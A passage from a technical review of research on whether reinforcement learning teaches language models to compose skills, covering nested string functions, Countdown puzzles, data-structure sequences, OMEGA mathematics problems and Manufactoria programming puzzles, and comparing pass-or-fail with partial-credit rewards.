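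Yuan and colleagues' results are more compatible with those of Yue and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest. A benchmark average can hide large gains on a few hard problems, which Yuan and colleagues call the "reranking illusion". Their experiment avoids this by scoring each nesting depth separately.

### From skipped functions to slips inside them

To compare the wrong answers, Yuan and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort the solutions to the depth-3 problems. The base model, the RFT model and the model trained on single functions failed in much the same way. They ignored the nesting in more than half of cases, for example by working out one function and stopping, and misread how the functions fitted together in more than 35 per cent.

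After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model no longer ignored the nesting. It solved 28.1 per cent of the problems, and its most common error (55 per cent) was now a mistake inside a single function. The classification counts a mistake as "atomic" only if the solution handles the nesting correctly, so the other models' mistakes of this kind mostly went uncounted. The 55 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that the model had become worse at single functions.

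The change is real, but the first stage of training may have created part of the problem that the second stage solved. An instruction-tuned model has already seen a lot of ordinary code with nested calls. Fine-tuning it on 116,000 solutions that each deal with one function could easily teach it to stop after one function. Reinforcement learning may then have restored its ability to handle nested calls and extended that ability to the newly memorised functions. Testing the original Llama model on nested calls, with the function definitions in the prompt, would help show whether reinforcement learning restored an old ability or taught a new one.

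### Transfer to an arithmetic puzzle

In Countdown, the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, 95, 14 and 18 can make 99 as 95 + 18 − 14. Yuan and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning on strings would help with this quite different task. They did not use reinforcement learning to train any of their models on Countdown, but some had learned its basic skills through RFT.

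On Countdown puzzles with three numbers, a model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved about 17 per cent. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20 per cent, and training on the mix that included nested pairs raised it to 35 per cent. With four numbers, the model trained on the mix solved about 6 per cent and the others almost none. A model with the same training on nested strings but no Countdown basics failed completely.

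Yuan and colleagues conclude that composition is a general skill that carries over wherever the model has the atomic skills. The comparison with single-function training does show that the benefit isn't a general effect of reinforcement learning. But Countdown is mainly a search for the right combination, whereas a nested call fixes the order of the steps in advance. The model could instead have carried over a habit of writing longer solutions and going back over them, as it does at length in its answer to the "htoek" problem.

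### More reliable steps as a rival explanation

Small gains in accuracy per step compound over a chain of steps. If errors are independent, raising accuracy per step from 95 to 99 per cent raises the success rate on a 30-step chain from 21 per cent (0.95³⁰) to 74 per cent (0.99³⁰). Reinforcement learning could therefore produce its largest gains on the most deeply nested problems without teaching the model anything about composition.

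Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this idea by training models on single steps only. They invented four symbolic systems that are unlikely to appear in pretraining data. In one, a traveller moves along a line, and the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7. Moving forward "ad" (3) and then back "ef" (33) is the same as moving back "ec" (30). They trained small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with GRPO for 100 steps on problems with one operation, then tested them on problems with two to five operations.

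Their account of what happens is a product. If a problem q consists of the steps s₁ to s_M, then

P(q) ≈ P(s₁) × P(s₂) × … × P(s_M)

A model that gets each of five steps right 30 per cent of the time solves the whole problem in 0.24 per cent of attempts (0.3⁵). Raising the accuracy of each step to 70 per cent increases this to 17 per cent (0.7⁵). The measured results followed this pattern fairly well. The product of the step accuracies correlated with accuracy on whole problems at between 0.69 and 0.96, although some of the Llama and Gemma models scored near zero on both before training.

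Training raised the success rate to at least one in eight on 22.6 per cent of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts. The average success rate on the problems that reached this threshold was about 60 per cent. Wang and colleagues regard these as new capabilities because they define capability as what a model can solve in a feasible number of attempts. But 128 failures are weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem. A problem with a success rate of 0.24 per cent would yield no correct answer in 128 attempts about 73 per cent of the time, but at least one in 1,024 attempts about 92 per cent of the time. The same training can be described as sharpening the model's performance on individual steps or as giving it a new ability to solve whole problems.

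The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations that they had previously done well, while the Qwen models mostly avoided such losses. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to the objective, which rewards a higher average even when performance on some problems falls.

### Why reliability alone can't explain the string results

Accuracy on single functions was not enough for Yuan and colleagues' model to do well on nested ones. The model scored 90 per cent on single functions, but below 25 per cent at depth 2 and near zero at greater depths. Multiplying the single-function accuracy across steps would predict 81 per cent at depth 2, 73 per cent at depth 3 and 66 per cent at depth 4.

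The prediction treats steps as independent, which is only an approximation. A step inside a chain can be harder than the same step alone, because it acts on inputs unlike those in single-step training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) includes this mismatch in a bound on failure. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) measured the effect with Yuan and colleagues' string functions, using a model that simulates programs line by line with the code in view. On the 15 functions it handled best, the model averaged 95.3 per cent for single calls, which would give 87 per cent at depth 3 and 79 per cent at depth 5 if steps were independent, but it scored 58 and 25 per cent. The same model made no errors at depth 5 on numbers, lists and other non-string data. Rahmani blames tokenisation, since a small change to a string can change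 all its tokens.

Agents can also complete more chains than you would expect from multiplying their single-task success rates. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), an agent completed 94.9 per cent of single tasks, which implies about 35 per cent of 20-task chains. It completed 72.7 per cent, partly because the grading doesn't recheck every intermediate result.

None of this comes close to explaining a drop from a predicted 73 per cent to almost nothing. String inputs badly hurt the performance of Rahmani's model, but it still solved more than half of the depth-3 problems. The error types also indicate that the model trained on single functions lacked something other than accuracy on each function, since it mostly failed by ignoring or misreading the nesting.

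Once the model could handle nesting, reliability became the main limit. A score of 64 per cent at depth 2 corresponds to 80 per cent accuracy per function, which would give 51 per cent at depth 3 and 41 per cent at depth 4. The actual scores were roughly half these figures or less, as expected if functions are harder inside a chain than alone. On ordinary mathematics, reliability may matter more from the start. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites experiments by Qin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning mainly made models more reliable on problems they already knew how to solve, while weak planning limited them on unfamiliar ones.

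### Learning single functions from chains of three

Yuan and colleagues taught single functions before composition. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, used 24 of the same functions but trained only on chains of three, in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They also varied how the functions connect, for example by passing both the first and second results to the third function.

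Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on single functions by 43.7 points over fine-tuning alone, even though the model had never practised them on their own. It also added 40.3 points, averaged over nesting depths, on combinations that neither training stage had included. The gain was much smaller on combinations from the training data, because accuracy on them was already high after fine-tuning. Kong and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning ties each function to the chains in which it appeared, while reinforcement learning makes the model try variations and so separates the function from those it usually appeared with.

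The large gain on single functions brings back the rival explanation that the model improves on chains because it gets better at each step. In one comparison, they started from the same fine-tuned model, which solved 4.8 per cent of unseen combinations at depth 4, and ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single functions or chains of three. Training on single functions raised the score to 14.8 per cent, and training on chains raised it to 42.6 per cent. The two trained models scored about the same when tested on single functions, so better accuracy on isolated functions can't easily explain the 28-point difference at depth 4.

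The smaller gain came from practice on single functions, which tripled the score here but was almost useless for deep problems in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. The likely reason is that Kong and colleagues had already included chains in their model's fine-tuning data. If a model can already compose functions, raising its accuracy on each step by about a third is enough to triple accuracy at depth 4, because 1.33⁴ is roughly 3.

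Kong and colleagues also removed eight functions from the reinforcement learning problems, and accuracy fell on chains that used those functions. Putting the functions back as isolated exercises did little for deeper chains, but putting them back inside chains recovered most of the lost accuracy. The earlier fine-tuning also mattered, as reinforcement learning brought accuracy on unseen depth-3 combinations to 55 per cent when fine-tuning had covered every function, compared with 36 per cent when it had left out four.

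### How much a model must know beforehand

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests models on facts about invented people instead of string functions. The questions require two skills, recalling facts the model memorised in training and reading new facts from the prompt. For example, a question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to remember the partner. Most of the experiments use Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small model.

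They compared supervised fine-tuning on the combined questions with fine-tuning on the two skills separately:

| Fine-tuning data | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an untrained relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |
| The two skills separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |

Direct practice led to much higher scores on familiar material but lower scores on relations that had never appeared in the training questions. Cheng and colleagues then trained both kinds of model with reinforcement learning on combined questions. The model that had learned both skills separately nearly doubled its scores on all three tests. Models that had learned only one of the skills didn't generalise well, and neither did models fine-tuned on a small share of the combined questions, although these had started from similar scores.

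Further supervised fine-tuning on the same 12,800 combined questions gave the best results on familiar chains, but reinforcement learning scored more than twice as high on untrained relations. The experiment also produced both pass@k patterns in the dispute over sharpening, depending on the starting model. When reinforcement learning started from a model that had learned both skills separately, the resulting model kept its lead over the starting model up to 512 attempts, but when it started from a model trained on combined questions, the starting model caught up after about 32.

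These skills are not quite "atomic", however, because the separate questions already linked two to five facts, either all from memory or all from the prompt. The models had therefore practised chaining facts, and reinforcement learning had to teach them to switch between sources within a chain. This makes the result easier to reconcile with *Select and Improve* (2026), in which reinforcement learning extended composition to longer chains only if supervised fine-tuning had included some composed examples.

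A model also needs to solve the composed problems occasionally, so that reinforcement learning has correct answers to reward. Yuan and colleagues' base model could solve some nested pairs. By contrast, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, took a small six-layer model that had learned string chains of one and two operations and trained it directly on chains of five. Even with twice the sampling budget, it never produced a correct answer and so never earned a reward.

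They then had the model work through such chains one operation at a time, feeding each answer into the next, and briefly fine-tuned it on the results. Only 77 per cent of the model's answers were correct, but after this warm-up, reinforcement learning improved it steadily. A 2-billion-parameter model already succeeded sometimes on Python programs that combine three functions, so there the warm-up mainly saved computation. The model reached 55.6 per cent with half the computing budget, while direct reinforcement learning reached 54.3 per cent with the full budget.

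### Composed problems outside the synthetic tasks

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a synthetic task is a limitation, since real problems rarely divide into such neatly separate skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea to existing problems with checkable answers, joining them so that one depends on the result of another. Models with 4 to 30 billion parameters were trained on pairs of joined problems and then tested on chains of three. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent after reinforcement learning on the original problems, and the 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent.

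These gains are large, but unlike the string experiment, they don't rule out the simpler explanation. If errors are independent, raising accuracy on each problem in the chain from 74 to 89 per cent would be enough to take the smaller model from 40 to 69 per cent overall.

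## Training on separate skills compared with training on combined tasks

In the string experiments, training on single functions did little to improve performance on deep chains unless the model had already learned to compose functions. Mathematics is a harder test of the same idea because its skills are harder to combine cleanly than string functions. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *OMEGA* that a model trained on two mathematical skills separately could rarely solve problems that needed both.

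### Mathematical skills practised apart

Sun and colleagues wrote 40 problem generators, each built around one method. For each pair of skills, they used GRPO to train an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on 500 easy problems for each skill and none that needed both. Accuracy on the separate skills often ended above 69 per cent. On one geometry skill, counting the regions formed by rotating a polygon with its diagonals, accuracy rose by nearly 70 points from 13 per cent. On the combined problems, most gains were around 6 points or less, and problems pairing greatest common divisors with polynomial roots showed no gain.

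In that pair, the training problems ask for the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, such as 21,385 and 2,961, or for the real roots of a polynomial. A combined problem asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. Both can be factored:

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The answer is x² + 1. A model that falls back on finding real roots will get this wrong, because the first polynomial has the real root 1 and the second has 2 and −2, so they seem to have nothing in common.

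This problem takes more than running two practised procedures in sequence, and Sun and colleagues chose such problems deliberately. Some of their combined problems are even less closely related to the skills they are paired with. One asks for the number of rectangles inside a regular 12-sided polygon, and its paired skills are polygon rotation and counting letter patterns in random words. Many people who had mastered both skills would miss the connection. A low score on these problems can therefore mean either that the model didn't see which skills applied or that it couldn't combine them.

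The test sets are small, with 20 to 50 problems each, so one problem changes accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points. In the best result, accuracy on the rectangle problems rose from 5 to 20 per cent. When Sun and colleagues trained on two unrelated skills instead, accuracy on the same problems ended at 2 per cent. Training on related skills seems to help somewhat, but the difference is only a handful of problems.

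Results were worse on problems that look familiar but need a new method, where accuracy mostly stayed near zero. In one case training did harm. The model had practised finding the rank of a matrix (the number of independent rows) by step-by-step elimination. The test matrices had a simple pattern, for example a 1 wherever the row and column numbers add up to an even number and a 0 everywhere else. Such a matrix has only two different rows, so its rank is 2 however large it is. The base model scored 70 per cent on these problems, and accuracy fell by 30 points after training. (DELTA, the successor to OMEGA, looks at problems that the base model never solves.)

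Sun and colleagues never trained on combined problems, so their experiment can't show whether doing so would have helped.

### Two kinds of training on the same tasks

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, by Yu He and colleagues, compares training on separate skills with training on combined tasks. Its tasks are synthetic exercises on data structures, and most of its experiments use Qwen3-4B, a small instruction-tuned model.

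He and colleagues describe each task as a dependency graph. A node is one use of a skill, and an arrow joins two nodes when the second needs the output of the first. Their running example is a binary search tree, in which smaller values go to the left of a node and larger ones to the right. Building a tree from the values 1, 2 and 3 takes three insertions:

1. Insert 1, which becomes the top of the tree.
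2. Insert 2, which is larger than 1 and goes to its right.
3. Insert 3, which is larger than both and goes to the right of 2.

Each insertion needs the tree that the previous one produced, so the graph is a line of three nodes. This is what He and colleagues call the first level of difficulty, in which one skill repeats along the line. At the second level, the line mixes several skills, such as insertions and deletions. At the third level, the graph splits into branches, and the model has to merge their results.

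He and colleagues trained one copy of the model on single operations and another on whole sequences, both with GRPO for 30 steps. The first two levels used arrays, binary search trees, hash maps, heaps and Bloom filters (compact records of which items a set contains). Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths of up to 30. For sequences, the length is both the initial size of the structure and the number of operations, so a problem of length 30 requires 30 correct updates in a row.

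When the task repeated one skill, training on single operations improved those operations but improved sequences only marginally. When the task alternated insertions and deletions, this training produced little or no gain on sequences, and performance stayed close to where it started regardless of the number of switches. Training on sequences clearly improved sequences in both tasks, and it worked about as well for single operations as training on those operations. He and colleagues saw the same pattern on the alternating task with OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

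Both kinds of training ran for the same number of steps, but training on sequences gave more practice per solution, because each solution contains 5 to 10 operations instead of one. This could explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it, because on the branching tasks every model was close to perfect on single operations, and the model trained only on single operations still scored near zero on all but the shortest combined problems.

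### Situations that single-operation practice leaves out

He and colleagues explain the result with a bound on how often a model fails a combined task:

P(failure) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on the single operations it practised. C is the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often a situation arises during a combined task to how often it appeared in practice. If practice covers every situation in the right proportion, C equals the number of steps, and the bound reduces to ordinary error compounding. If a combined task leads to situations that were rare in practice, C is larger, and a low error rate on single operations guarantees much less about the combined task.

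Their proof includes an extreme case in which a model inserts the numbers 1 to 30 into a list, one at a time, and always gets the last insertion wrong. Tested on the 30 insertions separately, the model is right 97 per cent of the time, but it never completes the whole chain. If its errors were independent, it would complete the chain in about 36 per cent of attempts.

Transfer from combined tasks to single operations is easier than the reverse, because a combined task begins with a single operation. If a mistake in that first operation always makes the final answer wrong, a model that solves 90 per cent of combined tasks gets at most 10 per cent of first operations wrong.

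The bound shows how single-operation training could fail, but not that these models failed for that reason. An array halfway through a sequence looks much like an array at the start of one, so single-operation training should already cover most of the arrays a model meets. The bound also assumes that only the current state matters, but a real model has to find that state in a long text that also contains outdated versions of it, and single-operation problems give no practice at this. One could test the explanation by training on single operations taken from the middle of sequences, with and without the preceding steps in the prompt.

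### Supervised fine-tuning and tool calls

He and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on step-by-step solutions that a program wrote from templates. The fine-tuned model did well on problems of the lengths it was trained on but much worse on longer ones, where the model trained with reinforcement learning performed better. Rejection fine-tuning would have been a closer comparison to reinforcement learning, because it uses solutions the model itself generates.

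Training on sequences had limits too. A model trained to build binary search trees improved only slightly on k-d trees, which sort points in two dimensions and need a splitting step it hadn't been trained on. Training directly on k-d trees gave a much larger gain.

A pilot study made the comparison in tool use, where the model must turn requests into calls to software functions. Training on 300 requests that each needed one call transferred poorly to requests that needed several, while training on 300 multi-call requests worked well for both. This is weaker evidence about composition than it seems, because a typical multi-call request asks for the weather in several cities, and none of those calls depends on the result of another. A model trained only on single-call requests may simply have learned to stop after one call.

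### Joining existing mathematics problems

Xu and colleagues' *Composition-RL* shows a similar benefit on ordinary mathematics. Their method links two existing problems through a number. In their example, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The values are 5 and 2, so the sum, which they name X, is 7. The second problem asks the model to simplify

2((5p + 1) − 2p·4) + (4 − 1÷3)(6p − 9)

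They replace the first 1 with Y and add the sentence "Y is 6 less than X". The answer is still 16p − 31. A model that finds only n = 5 gets Y = −1 and answers 16p − 35. The checker evaluates only the final answer, but in practice this also tests the first problem. Only 0.43 per cent of the solutions that Xu and colleagues analysed reached the right final answer with a wrong value for X.

The gains on chains of three, reported above for the smallest and largest of these pretrained Qwen3 models, also appeared at the sizes in between:

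| Model size | Reinforcement learning on original problems | Reinforcement learning on joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Part of the advantage of combined problems could come from their difficulty alone. Within 50 steps of the 4-billion-parameter run on original problems, the model solved more than half the problems in every rollout, and later about three-quarters. Those problems no longer gave a learning signal. Joining two easy problems makes a harder one, which the model sometimes fails and can still learn from.

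Two control experiments suggest that the link between the problems matters. With 12,000 training problems in each case, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3 per cent over six standard benchmarks after training on linked pairs and 28.1 per cent after training on the original problems. The average was 24.8 per cent when Xu and colleagues pasted the same pairs together without a link, and 28.0 per cent when they kept the link but supplied the intermediate value. The model therefore seems to benefit from having to work that value out.

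They also read through 40 cases in which the original model could solve both problems separately but not the joined version. It made 22 of its errors at the link between the problems, 7 in the first problem and 11 in the second. After training on joined pairs, it made 7, 1 and 5. This partly answers the objection that the model only became more reliable on each part, since most of the original errors were at the link. But they chose these cases because the original model had failed them, so it would probably have solved some on a second attempt without further training.

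### Longer puzzles and new structures

Most of the experiments above test longer chains of familiar steps rather than new arrangements of them. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tests length and arrangement separately, using Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle from Yuan and colleagues' transfer test. Every solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, and solutions that differ only in their numbers share a pattern, such as A/B + C. There are 18 patterns for three numbers and 96 for four. The usual Countdown datasets contain mostly additions and subtractions, so Park and colleagues built their own, in which each pattern appears nearly equally often.

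Small Qwen2.5 models were trained on puzzles with three and four numbers. On longer puzzles, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@32 rose from 2 to 68 per cent with five numbers and from 1 to 41 per cent with six. Its average accuracy was much lower, at 36 per cent with five numbers and 10 per cent with six, so it could often find a solution within 32 attempts but not reliably in a single attempt.

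To test new structures at a familiar length, they removed A/B + C and 14 related patterns from the training data and sampled 1,024 solutions to each test puzzle before and after training. Correct uses of A/B + C on the puzzles designed for it rose from 127 to 5,631. The base model had written this pattern 1,335 times across all the puzzles, mostly where it didn't fit, so training mainly taught the model when to use it. The gains were uneven, and correct uses of (A/B + C)/D rose only from 0 to 21.

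The shape of the tree affected how soon the model mastered a pattern. Balanced trees, with two numbers on each side of the last operation, came first. Trees with three numbers on the right came last. For patterns whose last operation is a division, the table gives the share of answers with each shape that were correct after training:

| Shape | Example | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
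| Balanced | (A + B)/(C − D) | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Three numbers on the left | (A/B − C)/D | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Three numbers on the right | A/(B − C/D) | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Park and colleagues attribute the difficulty to looking ahead. For example, one solution for the target 24 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), where the model has to write "8 ÷" before it has worked out that the bracket equals one third. In another experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote operations as functions, such as div(8, sub(3, div(8, 3))), so it had to choose the operation first for every tree shape. Balanced trees were still easiest, but the gap between left-heavy and right-heavy trees mostly disappeared, as expected if looking ahead causes the difficulty. However, that gap is clear only for the smallest model. At 7 billion parameters, it is well within the variation between runs, and it slightly reverses for subtraction.

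With supervised fine-tuning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the tree shapes in a different order. On four-number puzzles, it mastered right-heavy trees first and balanced ones last. Park and colleagues conclude that the usual order comes from reinforcement learning, not from the puzzle. However, the fine-tuned model gave its answer without any working, which could also change which shapes are hard, and the result comes from a single run.

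The hard shapes were necessary for training. When Park and colleagues left out right-heavy subtractions and divisions, or used only three-number puzzles, none of three runs succeeded. The models earned only the small reward for presenting an answer in the right format. With only four-number puzzles, all three runs succeeded.

### Tasks whose branches have to merge

The third level in He and colleagues' work shows how far combined training can fall short. The task is to build a segment tree, which repeatedly splits a list of numbers in half and stores a summary of every part, including the largest total of any run of consecutive numbers. In the list −1, 3, 2, −5, the best run in the left half is 3 alone, and the best in the right half is 2 alone. The best run overall is 3 and 2 together, which totals 5 and crosses the middle. To find it, the model needs the best run that ends at the right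 edge of the left half and the best run that starts at the left edge of the right half. It may have written down the left half's run many lines before it merges the two.

Models trained on whole trees did far better here than models trained on single operations, but their accuracy also dropped sharply as the lists grew longer. He and colleagues conclude that coordinating distant results is harder than handling long sequences or switching between skills. However, solving the balanced Countdown trees also requires merging two results, and these trees were the easiest shape to learn.

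The size of the task may explain much of the difference. A segment tree for 30 numbers takes 147 operations in He and colleagues' breakdown into skills, while a sequence of length 30 takes 30. The answer for the tree also has to list 59 nodes with six numbers each, and one wrong number makes the whole answer wrong. Even if the model got each number right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would produce a perfect answer only about 3 per cent of the time. Testing whether merging is harder in itself would require comparing branching and straight-line tasks with the same number of operations and answers of the same length.

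## Puzzles the base model never solves

In most of the experiments so far, the base model could solve at least some of the training problems, so reinforcement learning had correct answers to reward. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used puzzles from DELTA, a collection of synthetic programming problems. They chose puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter model failed to solve in 128 attempts. After training with a reward that changed partway through, the model solved all the test puzzles.

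### A programming language the model had never seen

Manufactoria is a browser game from 2010 in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols, such as blue, red, red (BRR), and the factory has to accept or reject the robot according to its tape. The factory's parts are pullers, which remove the first symbol and send the robot along a route that depends on that symbol's colour, and painters, which add a symbol to the end.

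Sun and colleagues rewrote the game in a small text language they created and wrote 14 families of new puzzles. Solutions to the original game existed only as images on old websites, so the model can't have seen solutions in this language, and the prompt has to include the language's rules. The main experiment uses a family called HAS, with 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. In each puzzle, the model must write a program that accepts a tape if it contains a certain pattern. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, is instruction-tuned.

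For the pattern BRRR, a correct program keeps track of how much of the pattern it has just read:

| Matched so far | Next symbol is B | Next symbol is R |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B | Nothing |
| B | B | BR |
| BR | B | BRR |
| BRR | B | Accept |

On the tape BRBRRR, the program reads B and R, then a second B. The second B breaks the match but could start a new one, so the program returns to "B", reads three Rs and accepts. The base model's program stops at the first mismatch, so it rejects this tape and every tape that starts with R. It also omits the keywords that the language requires for pullers.

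### From no reward to a sudden rise

Sun and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding the model:

1. **Pass or fail from the start.** A program scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Each training step used 16 rollouts on each of 48 puzzles. Groups in which every program fails give no learning signal, so training stagnated.
2. **Credit for each test passed.** A program that passes 6 of 10 tests now scores 0.6, so rollouts on the same puzzle get different scores and the model can learn from the differences. The score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs passing every test.
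3. **Partial credit, then pass or fail.** Starting from the model trained with partial credit, they switched back to the strict reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 per cent of programs were fully correct. Then the success rate shot up, and the final model solved 100 per cent of the test puzzles.

Partial credit probably stalls because a poor program can score well. A program that rejects every tape passes every test where rejection is the right answer. Partial credit also makes a correct program stand out less. Suppose that one of 16 programs is correct, eight pass 90 per cent of the tests and seven pass half. Partial credit gives the correct program an advantage of about +1.3 and each of the eight near misses +0.8, whereas pass-or-fail scoring gives the correct program +3.9 and all the others −0.3.

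Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking". The word usually describes a model that fits its training data early and does well on new data only much later, but here the model didn't succeed on the training puzzles themselves until late in training.

A long plateau followed by a sudden rise can occur without a sudden insight. While correct programs are rare, the number of groups that contain one is proportional to the success rate p. If each such group multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, p grows at a speed proportional to p², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent then takes about as long as all the later doublings together. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) also derives the plateau and the jump from the dynamics of training.

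The same pattern appeared with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on HAS, and with the 4-billion-parameter model on a second puzzle family, REGEX. Performance in the REGEX run collapsed when training continued. The published settings list only one random seed, so it is unclear how often such a run would succeed.

Luck can matter a great deal near the threshold. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) found this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using very small models trained from scratch on synthetic games. In these games a key usually opens a chest, but after two failures it is better to try another tool. The base models rarely did so. Out of 210 reinforcement learning runs, 138 learned to switch tools for none of the nine rules tested, 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 learned it for some of them.

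The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. About 10 such groups gave a run a 1 in 10 chance of learning to switch, about 35 gave even odds, and about 80 gave a 9 in 10 chance. At one level of rarity, no run learned the switch with the original training budget, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times as much. These thresholds apply only to that small synthetic world, but they suggest that a model that appears never to solve a puzzle may just need more attempts.

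The same caution applies to HAS. The model failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles. With 12,800 failures and no successes, its average success rate is below about 1 in 4,000 at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that upper limit, it would still write a correct program about once every six training steps, though the true rate may be far lower.

### Transfer to harder and combined bouncing-ball programs

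Sun and colleagues ran the transfer tests on a different task, with a separate training run. The model had to write a Python function that predicts the positions at a given time of objects bouncing inside polygon-shaped boxes. The training problems came from six families, each with one complication, such as a rotating box, a moving box, gravity or several objects. The base model could already solve some of the basic problems, so the reward was pass or fail throughout. After a long plateau, the training success rate jumped to about 70 per cent around step 200.

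| Test problems | Success after training |
|---|---|
| New problems at the training difficulty | 70–85% |
| Easy variants, one level harder | 50–75% |
| Medium variants | 15–50% |
| Hard variants | below 10% |
| Two complications combined | 60–70% |
| Special paths that repeat exactly | near zero |

The harder variants have faster objects and smaller boxes with more sides, so collisions are more frequent. Before training, the model could almost never solve the combined problems, such as a moving box with gravity. Its improvement on them contrasts with OMEGA, where training on two separate mathematical skills rarely helped with problems that needed both. Sun and colleagues suggest that a program can handle two complications by merging the code for each, whereas the mathematics problems require a new idea. That seems plausible, since a simulation can update the box and apply gravity in separate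 lines of code.

The last row of the table is meant to test whether the model can find a new method. In one case, an object travels straight back and forth inside a rotating polygon, because the polygon turns by exactly one side during each flight. A fully correct simulator would handle this case without any special method, so the failures may come from errors in the model's programs that these unusual paths expose.

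These tests also don't show whether a model can transfer a skill it learned starting from zero successes. The base model could already solve some bouncing-ball problems. It solved none of the HAS puzzles in Manufactoria, but the 100 test puzzles there only used new patterns of the same kind.

### What partial credit adds

A rise from zero to 100 per cent is hard to describe as sharpening in any practical sense. It shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve a whole family of problems it never solved before. But training also used partial credit, which ranked some wrong programs above others, so the result doesn't show that checking only the final answer would have been enough. Mathematics problems with a single final answer don't provide this information, and Sun and colleagues suggest using step-by-step checkers or proof software to supply it.

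The novelty of the learned method is also debatable. In its failed answer to the BRRR puzzle, the base model had already proposed the standard textbook approach, a "finite state machine" with states for each part of the pattern, but it made syntax errors and handled mismatches incorrectly. On this evidence, training taught the model to implement a familiar idea correctly in an unfamiliar language, which is a real gain in ability but a smaller one than inventing an algorithm.

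Partial credit did not help with every family. In the PREPEND family, the program must put symbols at the front of the tape. Painters only add to the end, so the program has to mark the end of the original tape, add the new symbols and then move the original symbols behind them one by one. The model's partial-credit score rose modestly and levelled off, and it never produced a fully correct program.

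On ordinary programming problems, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, found no lasting benefit from partial credit. They trained three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

| Reward | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 40.6% | 57.6% |
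| Partial credit | 40.9% | 55.6% |
| Partial credit for 256 steps, then pass or fail for 512 | 40.6% | 57.8% |

Partial credit sped up early learning in this case, but the advantage later disappeared. The version trained with pass-or-fail scoring and the one trained with partial credit throughout solved nearly the same training problems, differing on 97 of 3,521.

An example from Li and colleagues shows how partial credit can mislead. The task is to compute the product, modulo 12,345, of all the other cells for each cell of a grid. One program multiplies all the cells together and then divides by each cell in turn. It passes 84 per cent of the tests before the numbers get so large that it runs out of time. Another program takes a better approach but has a bug and passes fewer tests. Partial credit favours the first program, although the second is closer to a correct solution. Li and colleagues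 used another language model to classify the errors and found that in 57 per cent of 392 problems, training would reinforce at least one program with a bad approach while discouraging one that needed only small fixes.

The two results are compatible. The HAS puzzles all have the same kind of solution, so the first few correct programs can help with every other puzzle in the family. Ordinary programming problems need many different methods, and in Li and colleagues' experiments, models trained with pass-or-fail rewards alone could solve most of their training problems by the end. Partial credit seems most useful when successes are very rare and a high partial score indicates progress.

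### When the final verdict is enough

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse mathematically when a model can learn a chain of steps from the final verdict alone. In their simplified model, a language model already has a fixed set of operations and chooses one at each position in the chain. A checker accepts or rejects only the final result. Whether training reinforces a choice depends on its task-advantage ratio:

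ρ = P(correct answer | step chosen) / P(correct answer | step not chosen)

Suppose the model succeeds 30 per cent of the time when it chooses a step and 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't. The ratio of these success rates is 0.30/0.10 = 3, so training makes the step more likely. If the success rate is 10 per cent either way, the ratio is 1 and there is no signal on average. If the ratio is below 1, training makes the step less likely, even if it belongs to the correct method.

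Apart from constants, the average update is

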